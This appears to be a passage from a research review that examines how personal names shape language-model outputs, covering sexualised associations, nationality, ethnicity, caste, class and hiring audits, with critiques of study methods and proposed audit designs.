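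OpenAI has not published its training data, so all these figures are estimates. When the researchers tested their method on mC4, a public corpus, it estimated that 3.13% of the Chinese text was polluted, but the true figure was 2.14%. The method was less reliable for single categories such as adult content, and an estimate for one token could be further off.

The models often failed to handle these tokens. GPT-4o correctly explained 88.0% of normal Chinese tokens but 43.7% of the polluted ones, which include gambling and other spam as well as pornography. When asked to repeat a token, it succeeded with 96.0% of the normal tokens and 54.2% of the polluted ones. GPT-4-turbo, an older model without the polluted tokens in its vocabulary, repeated all of the same strings and explained 72.2% of them.

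Zhang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the models saw the strings in blocks of spam during pre-training, but hardly at all in post-training. As evidence, they cite a Chinese news page in mC4 on which one gambling phrase appears 67 times, and they note that the models tend to answer one spam phrase with others. Another possible explanation is that developers built the tokenizer from one sample of text and trained the model on another. A token that is common in the first sample but rare in the second also leads to strange replies. If OpenAI cleaned its data in between, the 0.5% would describe the tokenizer's sample, and the model might have seen her name much less often. Neither test measured whether her name makes a model write sexual text.

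What a model learns about such a name depends heavily on how developers clean their data. In *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) sampled the Chinese part of Common Crawl, a public web archive from which many training corpora derive. Adult content made up 24.7% of the text they counted in 2021, 28.0% in 2024 and 68.7% in 2026. In 11 prepared Chinese corpora, the share ranged from 0.04% to 76.1%. The researchers counted only tokens of at least three characters, so these figures are not shares of pages. Spam probably produces more of these longer tokens than ordinary prose does, because it repeats set phrases.

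A tokenizer trained on Chinese web pages contained 76,404 polluted tokens, and one trained on English pages contained 413. Zhang, Tang and colleagues warn against using these counts to compare how common pornography is in Chinese and English web text, because the equivalent English phrases break into words that look harmless.

### Nationality and kinship in pornographic text

The performer's name refers to someone who works in adult film, but an ordinary woman's name could acquire a sexual association indirectly, through the nationality, religion or family role it suggests. Pornographic text is full of these categories. *Flattening Fantasies* (Chandio, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.4 million video titles from one large site and compared 71 nationality tags. It scored each word by its frequency under a tag, multiplied by a factor that is larger when fewer tags share the word. "Sex"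 scores low because it appears everywhere, while "maid" scores high for French videos.

The 20 highest-scoring words for Saudi videos included "hijab" and "muslim". One title called a Christian performer Muslim. Titles tagged Indian often contained the Hindi words "bhabi" (sister-in-law) and "kaamwali" (maid). Uploaders replaced generic English terms with local ones in Indian, Indonesian and Turkish titles, so the sexual vocabulary used for a group differs by language.

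American titles had a similarity of 0.93 to a random sample of the whole site, on a scale where 1 is identical, compared with 0.53 for German titles. Canadian titles scored 0.80 despite being far fewer than German ones, so the number of videos doesn't explain the difference. The scores measure how distinctive each group's titles are, so they can't be used to rank groups by how sexualised they are. Chandio and colleagues did not study personal names or language models, and they did not trace the titles into any training corpus.

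Birhane and her co-authors found similar material in LAION-400M, a dataset that developers did use. It contains about 414 million captioned images from Common Crawl. In September 2021, searches on its public portal for "Indian", "Nigerian", "Aunty", "Maa" (mother) and "Abuela" (Spanish for grandmother) returned pornography. The portal ranked images with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text, so CLIP could have been partly responsible. To check, the researchers searched the captions directly and counted the matches whose caption or web address contained one of seven strings, such as "porn", "sex", "adult" or "hot".

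| Word | Captions with the word | Matched the filter | Matches that the dataset labelled "unlikely" to be unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi (South Asian) | 34,516 | 34% | 79% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28% | 38% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16% | 59% |

Birhane and colleagues conclude that the dataset's own labels are unreliable. Their filter is also crude, since it would count an "adult nun costume" as pornographic. They don't specify whether it matched parts of words, but if it did, it would also count every web address containing "photo". They didn't run a neutral word through the filter for comparison. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much pornography accompanies each word, though the search results leave little doubt that some does.

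A word's associations can depend on language. Hindi speakers use "Maa" and Spanish speakers use "Abuela" every day to talk about their families. In text written mainly in another language, pornographic titles could account for a much larger share of these words' occurrences, and a model trained on that text would learn a narrower meaning. The same could happen to a name that is common in one language and rare in another.

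### Sexualised images of women from some countries

Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on that dataset's larger successor, LAION-5B, reproduced some of these patterns. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, asked version 2.1 for front-facing photos of people from 27 countries, with 50 images per prompt. An automatic detector scored each image for sexually suggestive content. Prompts for women averaged 0.77 for Venezuela, 0.73 for Colombia, 0.62 for Mexico, 0.39 for India, 0.32 for the United States and 0.13 for Japan. For the United Kingdom, the paper gives 0.16 in one place and 0.11 in another. Prompts for men averaged 0.04.

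The generator also blacked out 17 of the 150 images for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru as too explicit, which probably lowered those averages. The ranking of the countries is more reliable than the exact scores. The detector's scores for its five categories are meant to be probabilities that sum to 1, but Colombia's averages for "sexy" and "neutral" alone add up to 1.24.

Japan scored low in Ghosh and Caliskan's image study, which used English prompts, whereas the Chinese tokens include a Japanese performer's name and an advertisement for Japanese pornography. This difference is consistent with a sexual association that is strong in Chinese text and weak in English, but it doesn't isolate the effect of language because one result concerns images and the other a vocabulary.

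These results come from an old model, and the prompts included the names of countries but not of women. More recent work on images still uses explicit labels rather than personal names. For example, the prompts in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) state the person's race and gender.

### The missing test on ordinary names

Swinger and colleagues found the closest evidence on ordinary names in word embeddings. In two embeddings trained on web text, groups of US first names matched sexual terms: "pornstar", "hottie" and "nubile" in one, and "maid" and "busty" in the other. American crowd workers rated these among the most offensive of the associations that fitted society's stereotypes. The list for the Google News embedding contained no sexual terms, which suggests that the source of the text matters even within English. However, the lists cover only a few groups from each embedding, and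 a match between fixed word vectors doesn't show that a current model will write anything sexual.

Models link names to group labels in their writing. *Marked Personas* (2023) requested stories about a woman of a stated ethnicity and found that the names Maria and Marisol were characteristic of the Latina characters, and Mei and Ling of the Asian ones. The association might also work in reverse, from a name to the group and then to sexual stereotypes about that group, but each step could weaken the effect.

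No published study appears to have swapped ordinary women's names and measured the sexual content of the resulting text, in any language. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* (2025) did something similar by sending four chatbots sexual requests at several levels of explicitness. But it used only English, and its sample role-play prompts all feature a girlfriend called Amy.

A name-substitution audit in two languages could settle the question. Researchers would take perhaps 100 women's names from each of two groups, A and B, and match them for frequency and number of tokens in both languages. They would leave out names dominated by one famous bearer, but add a few performers' names as a check that the measure can detect an association at all. Native speakers would write innocuous story openings in each language. A classifier, tested against human raters in that language, would then mark each continuation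 as sexual or not, with the name hidden. The result of interest is

D = (p_A − p_B in language 1) − (p_A − p_B in language 2)

where *p* is the share of sexual continuations. If *D* differs from zero, the effect of the names depends on the language. Suppose that about 1% of continuations are sexual and that names within a group vary with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. With 500 continuations per name, or 200,000 in total, the standard error of *D* would be about 0.22 points, so a difference of half a point would be detectable.

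If a name with a strong sexual association also triggers more refusals, a model could produce less sexual text for it than for other names, which would hide the association. In *Examining Multimodal Gender and Content Bias in ChatGPT-4o* (2024), ChatGPT-4o accepted a sexual phrase about a man in 23% of trials and the same phrase about a woman in none. The audit should therefore count refusals separately and include models without post-training, which rarely refuse.

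Researchers could also read the probabilities of sexual words directly from open models. *RPAM* (2026) measures how strongly models associate typically Black and white American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, and researchers could replace those words with sexual and neutral ones. Adding prompts that keep a name's Latin spelling in Chinese text would help separate the effect of the language from that of the script.

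## Nationality, ethnicity, caste and class inferred from names

A name can also suggest where someone comes from and their social position. Researchers have tested these inferences by asking models to choose between two named people, predict a named student's grades, write about a named character or score a named applicant. In these experiments, names usually affect outputs most when the prompt contains little other information, and much less when it includes a full résumé or interview.

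### Nationality names and nationality labels

BBQ, short for Bias Benchmark for QA, is a set of multiple-choice questions from 2021 that tests models for social stereotypes. Its nationality questions describe short scenes involving two people or families. In one, an estate agent is selling a home owned by an Indian family and another owned by an Iraqi family, and the question is which home is hard to sell because it smells. Nothing in the scene settles this, so the correct answer is "unknown". A second version of each scene adds a sentence that does settle the question.

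In *Obscured but Not Erased*, Pelosio, Batra and colleagues (2025) replaced the nationalities with first names, so that the two homes belonged to Santhosh's family and Hussein's family. They collected five female and five male names for each nationality and drew from these lists three times for every question, which produced 9,240 prompts. They gave the original and rewritten questions to six models, all now outdated.

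To measure stereotyping, they calculated

s = (2n_s − n) / n

where *n* is the number of answers that pick one of the two people and *n_s* is the number of those that fit the stereotype. The score is 1 if every such answer fits, 0 if half of them do and −1 if none do. For scenes without enough information, the bias score is *s* multiplied by the share of wrong answers. The table gives the results for these scenes, with *s* converted into the share of wrong answers that fit the stereotype.

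| Model | Wrong answers: labels / names | Wrong answers fitting the stereotype: labels / names | Bias score: labels / names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5% / 3% | 84% / 58% | 0.035 / 0.006 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19% / 14% | 77% / 55% | 0.102 / 0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet | 18% / 12% | 80% / 65% | 0.107 / 0.035 |
| Claude Haiku | 62% / 59% | 73% / 58% | 0.290 / 0.091 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10% / 6% | 74% / 59% | 0.046 / 0.012 |
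| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16% / 15% | 68% / 59% | 0.057 / 0.027 |

Names lowered every model's bias score by 53% to 86%. Most of the drop came from the models' picks being closer to an even split (second column), though they still picked a person too often. When the scene contained the answer, all the bias scores with names were within 0.01 of zero.

Names produced less bias than labels on the measure of stereotyping. Pelosio and colleagues nevertheless conclude that names obscure bias without removing it, emphasising that the models retained between 65% and 96% of their errors in the scenes without enough information. But those errors do not necessarily reflect bias, since a model that picks Santhosh or Hussein at random is wrong just as often as one that always follows the stereotype.

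It is unclear why *s* is lower with names than with nationality labels. A model might link a name to the intended nationality but apply the stereotype less readily, or it might not make the link at all. Many names are used in several countries. Mohammed, for example, is now among the most common names for newborn boys in the United Kingdom. If a model linked a name to the intended nationality a third of the time, and otherwise chose evenly between the two people, *s* would fall to a third of its value even if the stereotype were just as strong. The scores fell to between 17% and 52% of their values with labels, which fits this account but doesn't confirm it. Pelosio and colleagues did not ask the models which nationality they assigned to each name. If failure to make the link explains the lower scores, people with easily recognised names may face almost as much bias as the labels produce,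 which the average score would not show.

They also report that larger models' mistakes follow stereotypes more often than smaller models' mistakes do. The evidence is clear with labels but weak with names, where Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash had almost identical values of *s* and GPT-4o made so few errors that its value is very uncertain.

### Ethnicity in descriptions and character profiles

Earlier work on ethnicity compared how probable a model finds the same sentence with different names in it. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2024), in *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?*, built a dataset called GlobalBias from 400 first names, ten for each of 40 groups such as Chinese women and Arab men. They combined the names with 730 descriptions in three sentence templates and calculated the perplexity of all 876,000 sentences:

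PPL = exp(−(1/m) × Σ_i log P(x_i | preceding tokens))

Here *m* is the number of tokens and *x_i* is the *i*-th token. A lower perplexity means a more probable sentence. If a sentence about being good at math has an unusually low perplexity when it contains the name Jingzhen, the model associates the name with the skill.

Some names raise the perplexity of any sentence they appear in because they are rare. The researchers therefore adjusted each score for its group's average over all descriptions. The printed formula multiplies by this average where it would need to divide. This is probably a misprint, since in five of seven models the adjustment improved the match with stereotypes reported by people.

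In Llama 3 8B, 147 of the 730 descriptions were significantly linked to at least one group. Chinese women's names matched "good at math" and "quiet", and Arab men's names matched "terrorist". The total is weak evidence by itself. Each description was tested against 40 groups at a 1% threshold, so about a third would match at least one group by chance if the scores were independent and normally distributed. The content of the matches is more convincing. For example, "Hindu" matched Indian names and "Shinto" matched Japanese ones.

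Siddique and colleagues also had four models write three character profiles for every name and told them to avoid stereotypes. Claude 3 Opus made Kazuyo a 45-year-old Shinto librarian who enjoys bonsai and origami. A classifier then predicted the name's group from the profile alone. Its accuracy ranged from 18.3% for Llama 3 70B to 33.3% for GPT-4o, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Profiles of the same name may have been in both the training and test sets, which would make these figures somewhat too high.

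The classifier's accuracy measures how much the profiles differ, not how harmful the differences are. Describing a character with a Thai name as Buddhist reflects what is typical of Thailand, while describing the character as submissive repeats a stereotype, but both details help the classifier. Religion was generally the most useful clue. Leaving out socio-economic status slightly raised accuracy for all four models, so there is no sign that the profiles linked ethnicity to class.

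### Why "Asian" names should not be pooled

Broad ethnic categories can conceal large differences. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to predict a student's school math score, their score in the AMC 10, an American math competition, a suitable hourly wage as a research assistant, and their likelihood of becoming a CEO on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompts contained no information about the student except a first and last name. For each of five groups, the researchers combined 100 first names with 50 last names. They added 20,000 names with a White first name and a last name from another group, for a total of 45,000. These are the averages for boys' names:

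| Names | School math | Math competition | Hourly wage | Becoming a CEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 87.8 | 135.6 | $20.4 | 7.7 |
| Indian | 85.6 | 128.4 | $20.1 | 7.1 |
| White | 84.7 | 133.9 | $20.1 | 7.2 |
| Hispanic | 82.2 | 122.9 | $18.5 | 6.2 |
| Thai | 79.2 | 113.2 | $17.9 | 5.6 |

The average school score is 84.2 for the three Asian groups and 84.7 for White names. A study with a single "Asian" category would therefore have found almost no difference, even though Chinese names scored 3.1 points above White names and Thai names 5.5 points below. All the Southeast Asian names in the experiment were Thai, so the result may not hold for Vietnamese or Filipino names.

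Girls' names received higher predicted school scores than boys' names in every group, by 0.6 to 2.0 points, but lower predicted wages, by 10 to 50 cents. White girls had the highest predicted likelihood of becoming a CEO, at 8.3, while Chinese and Indian girls scored slightly below the boys.

The highest-ranked group also depends on the model. Llama 3.2 refused most of Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo's requests but did predict competition scores and wages. Its predicted competition scores averaged 95 for both White and Indian names, 91 for Chinese names, 89 for Hispanic names and 84 for Thai names. Thai names ranked last in both models.

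The order of the groups is more reliable than the size of the gaps. A later table in the same paper, on Western first names, has quite different GPT-4o-mini averages for the same groups. White boys' competition score drops from 133.9 to 122.8 and Thai boys' rises from 113.2 to 121.8, so the gap shrinks from almost 21 points to one. The researchers don't discuss this change. In the later table, a White first name raises a Thai girl's predicted school score by 1.8 points and lowers a Chinese boy's by 2.1.

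The gaps between groups would probably be smaller for a student whose work the model could read.

### Arab and Western names in Arabic stories

The experiments so far used English prompts. Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, asked models in Arabic for stories about characters with Arab or Western names. They extracted the adjectives and calculated an odds ratio for each one:

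OR(a) = [W_a / (W − W_a)] / [A_a / (A − A_a)]

*W_a* is the number of times adjective *a* occurs in the stories with Western names, and *W* is the total number of adjectives in those stories. *A_a* and *A* are the same counts for Arab names. A ratio above 1 means the adjective is more typical of Western characters.

Across the models, "poor" was more typical of Arab characters and "wealthy" of Western ones. Stories about Arab men also contained more adjectives related to traditionalism and dominance, while stories about Western men contained more related to likeability and high status. The stories often described Arab characters as "born into a poor and modest family". Arab names are ordinary for most readers of Arabic, so these stories associate poverty with most speakers of the language.

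The name may also change where the story takes place. A model might set a story about a character with a Western name in a richer country, and the family's wealth could follow from that. Repeating the test with a fixed city in the prompt would help show whether the setting explains the difference in wealth. The analysis focuses on the 50 adjectives with the highest ratios and the 50 with the lowest, so it describes the most distinctive words rather than the typical story.

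Arab names also led to more errors in simpler tasks. Most models were better at identifying people's names in Arabic text when the names were Western, by around 5 points on a 100-point accuracy measure. Nearly all the sentiment classifiers were more likely to miss positive sentiment when a sentence contained an Arab name or other Arab term.

Naous and colleagues suspect that the amount of Western content in Arabic training text contributes to these differences. In a follow-up, *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) attribute the bias to imbalances in pre-training data and to mismatches in tokenization. Names are also harder to identify in Arabic because many first names are ordinary words, such as Amal, which means "hope", and the script has no capital letters to distinguish them. A model therefore mixes what it learns about such a name with what it learns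 about the word.

### Caste surnames in India

Indian surnames often indicate caste, a hereditary social rank. India's constitution gives special protection to the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which have historically faced severe discrimination. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) examined how four current open models treat these surnames when inventing names and when scoring applicants.

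When Roy and colleagues asked for names of people in various occupations, between 7.6% and 11.3% of the results had a surname they associated with the Scheduled Castes or Tribes. These groups made up 29.4% of the population in a 2011 census. The true shortfall is probably smaller, because many members of these groups have surnames that are common across castes, such as Kumar, so this count would miss them. Gender was much more lopsided, with women's names given to fewer than 0.3% of the invented orthopaedic surgeons but at least 91% of the obstetricians and gynaecologists.

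The researchers then made 80 versions of each résumé, using 40 male and 40 female Indian first names and surnames from the protected and the other groups. They found no statistically significant relationship between the type of surname and the applicant's score or chance of being shortlisted.

A separate résumé test used 400 first names to represent ethnic groups rather than castes, with 40 male and 40 female names each for White, Black, Hispanic, Asian and South Asian people. Three of the four models showed no significant differences between groups. The fourth, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed 29. For example, it gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. Because the test used a single "Asian" group, it could have missed a difference like the one between Chinese and Thai names.

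An earlier study of job interviews, *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025), also found no significant effect of caste. The researchers had GPT-4o rate 50 transcripts of practice interviews with Indian students, each under eight types of name. The names, drawn from a list of 60, were male or female, North or South Indian, and upper or lower caste. Neither caste nor region significantly affected any of the four ratings, which included hireability and storytelling. Gender had a small effect on two of the ratings, but it was no longer significant when the researchers compared men's and women's names directly.

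Clues other than names could also have revealed the students' origin. In another part of the study, Rao and colleagues removed all names and places and compared Indian candidates with British and Irish ones. The Indian candidates still scored 0.44 points lower on a five-point hireability scale after the researchers controlled for features such as sentence length and vocabulary. This could reflect a preference for British ways of speaking, but work experience might explain some of the gap, because the Indian candidates were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the others were 30 or older.

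### Why studies of caste disagree

Other studies have found that caste does matter. According to Roy and colleagues, *Caste And Occupational Identity In Large Language Models* (Zaveri and Shah, 2025) found that models shortlisted names from dominant castes more often. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models for advice on salaries and prices, in English and in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The prompts stated one attribute of the person at a time, such as caste, religion or disability. The recommended figures differed by 20.2% on average between otherwise identical prompts.

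Part of the disagreement comes from the way these studies measure differences. The 20.2% is an average, over all six types of attribute, of

Δ = 100 × |S_a − S_b| / [(S_a + S_b)/2]

where *S_a* and *S_b* are the figures for two groups. Because of the absolute value, Δ is positive whichever group does better, and opposite differences can't cancel out.

Two examples from Roy and colleagues illustrate the consequence. GPT-OSS-120B scored one résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname they class as protected, and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. Nemotron-3-Ultra scored another résumé 78 under Sneha Yadav, whose surname is from the disadvantaged group, and 55 under Sneha Jha. Δ is 34.6% in both cases, but the differences favour opposite groups and average to zero. Roy and colleagues selected these pairs after seeing the results, so they are evidence of how much individual scores vary, not of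 a caste effect.

The average Δ can therefore be large even when no group is disadvantaged overall. Nair and colleagues also check whether the groups keep the same order from one prompt to the next, which is a better test of consistent bias. Comparing the 20.2% with the effect of a harmless change in wording would show how much of it comes from simply changing the prompt.

A second explanation is that a stated caste is explicit, while a model has to infer caste from a surname. Neither Roy and colleagues nor Rao and colleagues report testing whether their models could identify caste from the names, and Rao and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have failed to do so. The lower bias scores for names in the BBQ experiment fit this explanation, but it can't explain Zaveri and Shah's result, because they also used names.

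The task and the instructions may also matter. Rao and colleagues told GPT-4o not to speculate about the candidate's background, and removed places and universities that could have reinforced the impression given by the name. In both hiring experiments, the model also had detailed evidence about the applicant. A request to invent a surgeon's name contains no such evidence, so the model's associations influence the answer more.

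Finally, the null results might be imprecise. Neither study reports how large an effect it can rule out, and Rao and colleagues calculated the required sample size for comparing countries, not names. A test like Abdullah X's, which checks whether an effect is small enough to count as practically nil, would address this.

On current evidence, a caste surname probably has at most a small average effect on how a model scores a detailed application, although caste patterns appear in the names that models invent. Researchers could settle the remaining disagreement directly by giving the same models the same résumés with a caste surname, a stated caste, both or neither.

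### Isolating class

Class is the least well isolated of these signals because few names indicate class alone. Gaddis found that American names that clearly signal race tend to signal class too. An Arab name in a story may suggest a poorer country, and an Indian surname may suggest a region and a traditional occupation as well as a caste. GlobalBias did not group names by class.

*Algorithmic Inheritance* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and Maes, 2025) compared 600 surnames from the United States and Thailand, including those of prominent American dynasties and others bestowed by Thai royalty. These legacy names affected language models' judgements of wealth and intelligence. As a control, the study included alternative spellings that sound like other surnames on the list.

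The variants help separate a name's social meaning from its sound, but they don't isolate class. To take an invented example, "Rokefeller" sounds like "Rockefeller" but is much rarer and has no famous bearers. If a model treats the two differently, it may be using what it has learned about one family rather than a general association between surnames and the upper class.

A better test would compare first names within a single ethnic group. Researchers would use birth records to find names whose bearers share an ethnicity, gender and decade of birth but have parents with very different levels of education. DaQuan and Jabari are one such pair from New York. The two sets of names should also match in frequency and number of tokens, and exclude names associated mainly with one person.

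A model, like the Americans in Gaddis's survey, may recognise the ethnicity of some names more easily than others, so matching the birth records is not enough. The researchers should also ask each model, in separate conversations, to estimate the ethnicity and parental education behind every name, and keep only pairs with the same estimated ethnicity and different estimated parental education.

They could then score the same application under both sets of names, once without any family background and once with the same stated background for everyone, such as parents who both left school at 16. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026) used a related design for matchmaking, varying stated caste and five levels of income in the same profiles. If *D₀* is the gap between the two sets of names without a stated background and *D₁* is the gap with one, then

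1 − D₁/D₀

estimates how much of the gap comes from what the model infers about the family. For example, if the gap falls from 2 points to 0.5, the estimate is 75%. The calculation is only useful if *D₀* is clearly different from zero. The researchers should also try several family backgrounds, because an unusual one could dominate the score and shrink every other difference.

The same method could separate the effects of caste and income in India. Researchers would choose surnames from the same state, to hold region constant, and combine each with several stated family incomes. If the model's outputs still differed between surnames at the same income, the cause would be something other than income, most likely caste.

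## Name swaps in hiring decisions

Employers can use a language model to score each résumé on its own, choose between two applicants, rank a shortlist, search a large pool for the résumés closest to a job description, or write summaries for a recruiter or another model. Researchers have swapped names in all of these tasks, and their results often conflict. Even a single model can favour a group in one task and disadvantage it in another.

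### What each kind of question can detect

Besides swapping names, Roy and colleagues tested how well different question formats detect a change in qualifications. They started with résumés that met every requirement of a job, then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones. Scores from 0 to 100 reflected these changes most reliably, followed by ratings from 1 to 5 and then yes-or-no decisions. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the résumé lost three required qualifications, yet the model still shortlisted it every time. An audit that uses only yes-or-no decisions could therefore miss a name effect that scores would reveal.

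Comparisons have a different weakness, because models respond to the order of the applicants. When Roy and colleagues showed four models two résumés, all four picked the stronger one significantly more often when it came second, and two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first. In other experiments, models favour the first applicant. Researchers can cancel out the effect by varying the order, but an employer may submit a list only once. If that list is alphabetical, an applicant called Abbott gains or loses because of the surname, whatever group it suggests.

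### Four audits from 2024

The models in these audits are now obsolete, but the designs are still in use. In *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024) asked five models to write an email telling a job applicant the outcome of their application. The prompt didn't give the outcome, so the model had to choose. The researchers used 300 first names, 50 for men and 50 for women in each of three groups (White, Black and Hispanic Americans). They combined these with up to 820 prompts that varied the job, the wording and a brief statement of the applicant's qualifications. A classifier that could not see the names then sorted more than two million emails into acceptances and rejections.

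The gap between the groups with the highest and lowest acceptance rates ranged from 1.6 percentage points in the largest Llama 2 model to 3.8 in GPT-3.5. Hispanic men's names had the lowest rate in three of the five models, although An and colleagues describe them as uniformly the least successful. White women's names had the lowest rate in Mistral-7B, and Hispanic women's names did in the largest Llama 2. Black women's names had the highest rate in three models, unlike in Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment.

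These averages understate the effect on borderline applicants. Mistral-7B accepted at least 98% of applicants described in the prompt as highly qualified and fewer than 0.4% of those described as not qualified, whatever their names. Among those described as "somewhat qualified", it accepted 52.8% of White men and 42.9% of White women.

In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) simulated the search stage with three embedding models, which turn a whole document into one vector. They selected the 10% of résumés whose vectors were most similar to that of a job description. The pool contained 554 résumés from nine occupations, each copied under names from every group. White names were significantly overrepresented in 85.1% of the tests and Black names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%.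 White men's names had the advantage over Black men's in every test.

The choice of names could reverse which race had the advantage. In these tests, the White names were about 5.5 times as frequent in a large text corpus as the Black men's names, to mirror the ratio of White to Black people in the US population. When Wilson and Caliskan used White names that were about as rare as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of the tests and White names in 22.2%. Matching the names by frequency comes closer to isolating race, though the original comparison is closer to what real applicants would experience. Their statistical test counts selected résumés rather than names, so with only 20 names for each combination of race and gender, a few unusual names could make many of the tests significant.

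Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 two tasks. In the first, the model had to pick one person for a job from a list of eight names, with one male and one female name each for White, Black, Hispanic and Asian Americans. The only other information about the candidates was that they had similar education and experience. GPT-3.5 chose White women's names most often in 28 of 40 occupations, and Llama 3 did so in 26.

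In the second task, the same models recommended a salary for one person at a time, and women's names no longer had an advantage. Given only a name and an occupation, Llama 3 recommended significantly lower salaries for women's names than for men's in 11 of 28 occupations and higher salaries in one, poet. For surgeons, its recommendations ranged from 10% below average for Black women's names to 13% above average for White men's. When Nghiem and colleagues added a biography without gender cues, women's names still received lower salaries in most of the occupations with a significant gap, but those gaps averaged only 1.2% in Llama 3 and 0.7% in GPT-3.5.

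Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used the most realistic material. They obtained applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district through a public records request, and kept 801 that included both a résumé and a recorded interview. They made eight versions of each application by changing the name, pronouns and other signs of race and gender, so the effects they measured do not come from names alone. Eight models rated every version from 1 to 5.

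The models generally gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men, and to Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants than to White ones. For GPT-3.5, the pattern held when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview, or moved the job to a mostly White district in West Virginia. When asked to state each applicant's race and gender, the models matched the intended group more than 90% of the time in most cases, so they had detected the signals.

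### Choosing between a man and a woman

In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. Each model then saw the same CVs with the names swapped. Over 70 professions and 30,690 decisions, the models chose the candidate with the woman's name 56.9% of the time. The preference was statistically significant in every model.

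A model that judged only the CVs would pick the same one both times, and so would choose one man and one woman. If *w* is the share of pairs in which the model chose the woman both times, and *m* the share in which it chose the man both times, then

women's share = 1/2 + (w − m)/2

A share of 56.9% means that *w* exceeds *m* by 13.8 percentage points. So in at least 13.8% of pairs, or about one in seven, the model chose whichever CV had the woman's name.

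When Rozado had the models rate the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the advantage for women's names was negligible. One likely reason is that two good CVs can both receive an 8, but when a model has to pick one, a slight preference can decide between nearly tied candidates.

A second experiment makes it unlikely that the models just pick the woman's name regardless of the question. *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026), a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, describes how 20 models chose between a man and a woman for welcome outcomes such as a promotion or a mortgage. They chose the woman 56.4% of the time when the documents stated each person's gender, and 54.1% when only the name indicated it. For unwelcome outcomes such as layoffs and evictions, with gender stated, they chose the woman 48.7% of the time.

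Other models have favoured men. In *Who Gets the Callback?*, Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025) had mid-sized open models choose between equally qualified men and women for 332,044 real job advertisements from India. eWeek's *AI Hiring Tools ‘Systematically Recommend Women for Lower-Wage Roles’* (2025) reports that the models recommended men more often, especially for better-paid jobs.

### Why the direction changes

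In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model answered "yes" or "no" to applications for entry-level jobs, presented in 24,024 pairs that were identical except for a distinctively Black or White name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5, said yes to applications with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. None of the later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women. Newer models may differ from older ones because developers changed their post-training.

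Gao and colleagues suggest that pre-training gave models the pro-White pattern found in society, that developers then overcorrected it, and that later methods brought the models closer to neutrality. OpenAI's models fit this account, since GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap. The race and gender gaps also tended to move together across models, as they might if one training method caused both. But the experiment includes only one model from 2023 and doesn't compare any model before and after post-training, so it cannot establish the cause.

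Three of the four 2024 audits also tested GPT-3.5, and the direction of its preferences depended on the task.

| Task for GPT-3.5 | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Write an acceptance or rejection email | An and colleagues | Highest acceptance rate for Hispanic women, lowest for Hispanic men |
| Pick one of eight names | Nghiem and colleagues | White women most often chosen in 28 of 40 occupations |
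| Recommend a salary from a biography | Nghiem and colleagues | Slightly less for women in most occupations with a significant gap |
| Rate a full teaching application | Gaebler and colleagues | Higher ratings for women and for Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants |
| Say yes or no to an entry-level applicant | Gao and colleagues | More callbacks for White names and for men |

The studies may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, and their lists of names differ. Even so, the results vary so much that it is hard to attribute the direction of a preference to the model's generation alone. Overcorrection may explain part of the trend, but the task also matters.

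The wording of a prompt seems to matter less than the task itself. Rewording had little effect on Gaebler and colleagues' results. Vohra and Ravikiran also found little effect (−0.01) when they compared names on the same applications. Without that control, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings for Black names by 0.32 points relative to White ones, because the Black names in that subset happened to be attached to weaker applications. The wording of the job advertisement may matter more. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026), a study of Japanese résumés, cites evidence that ChatGPT reproduces the gendered language of advertisements when it evaluates candidates.

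More information about the applicant probably reduces the influence of a name, since salary gaps were smaller when prompts included biographies. However, realistic prompts also describe the employer, and Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that adding company details could produce gaps that did not appear with a simpler prompt.

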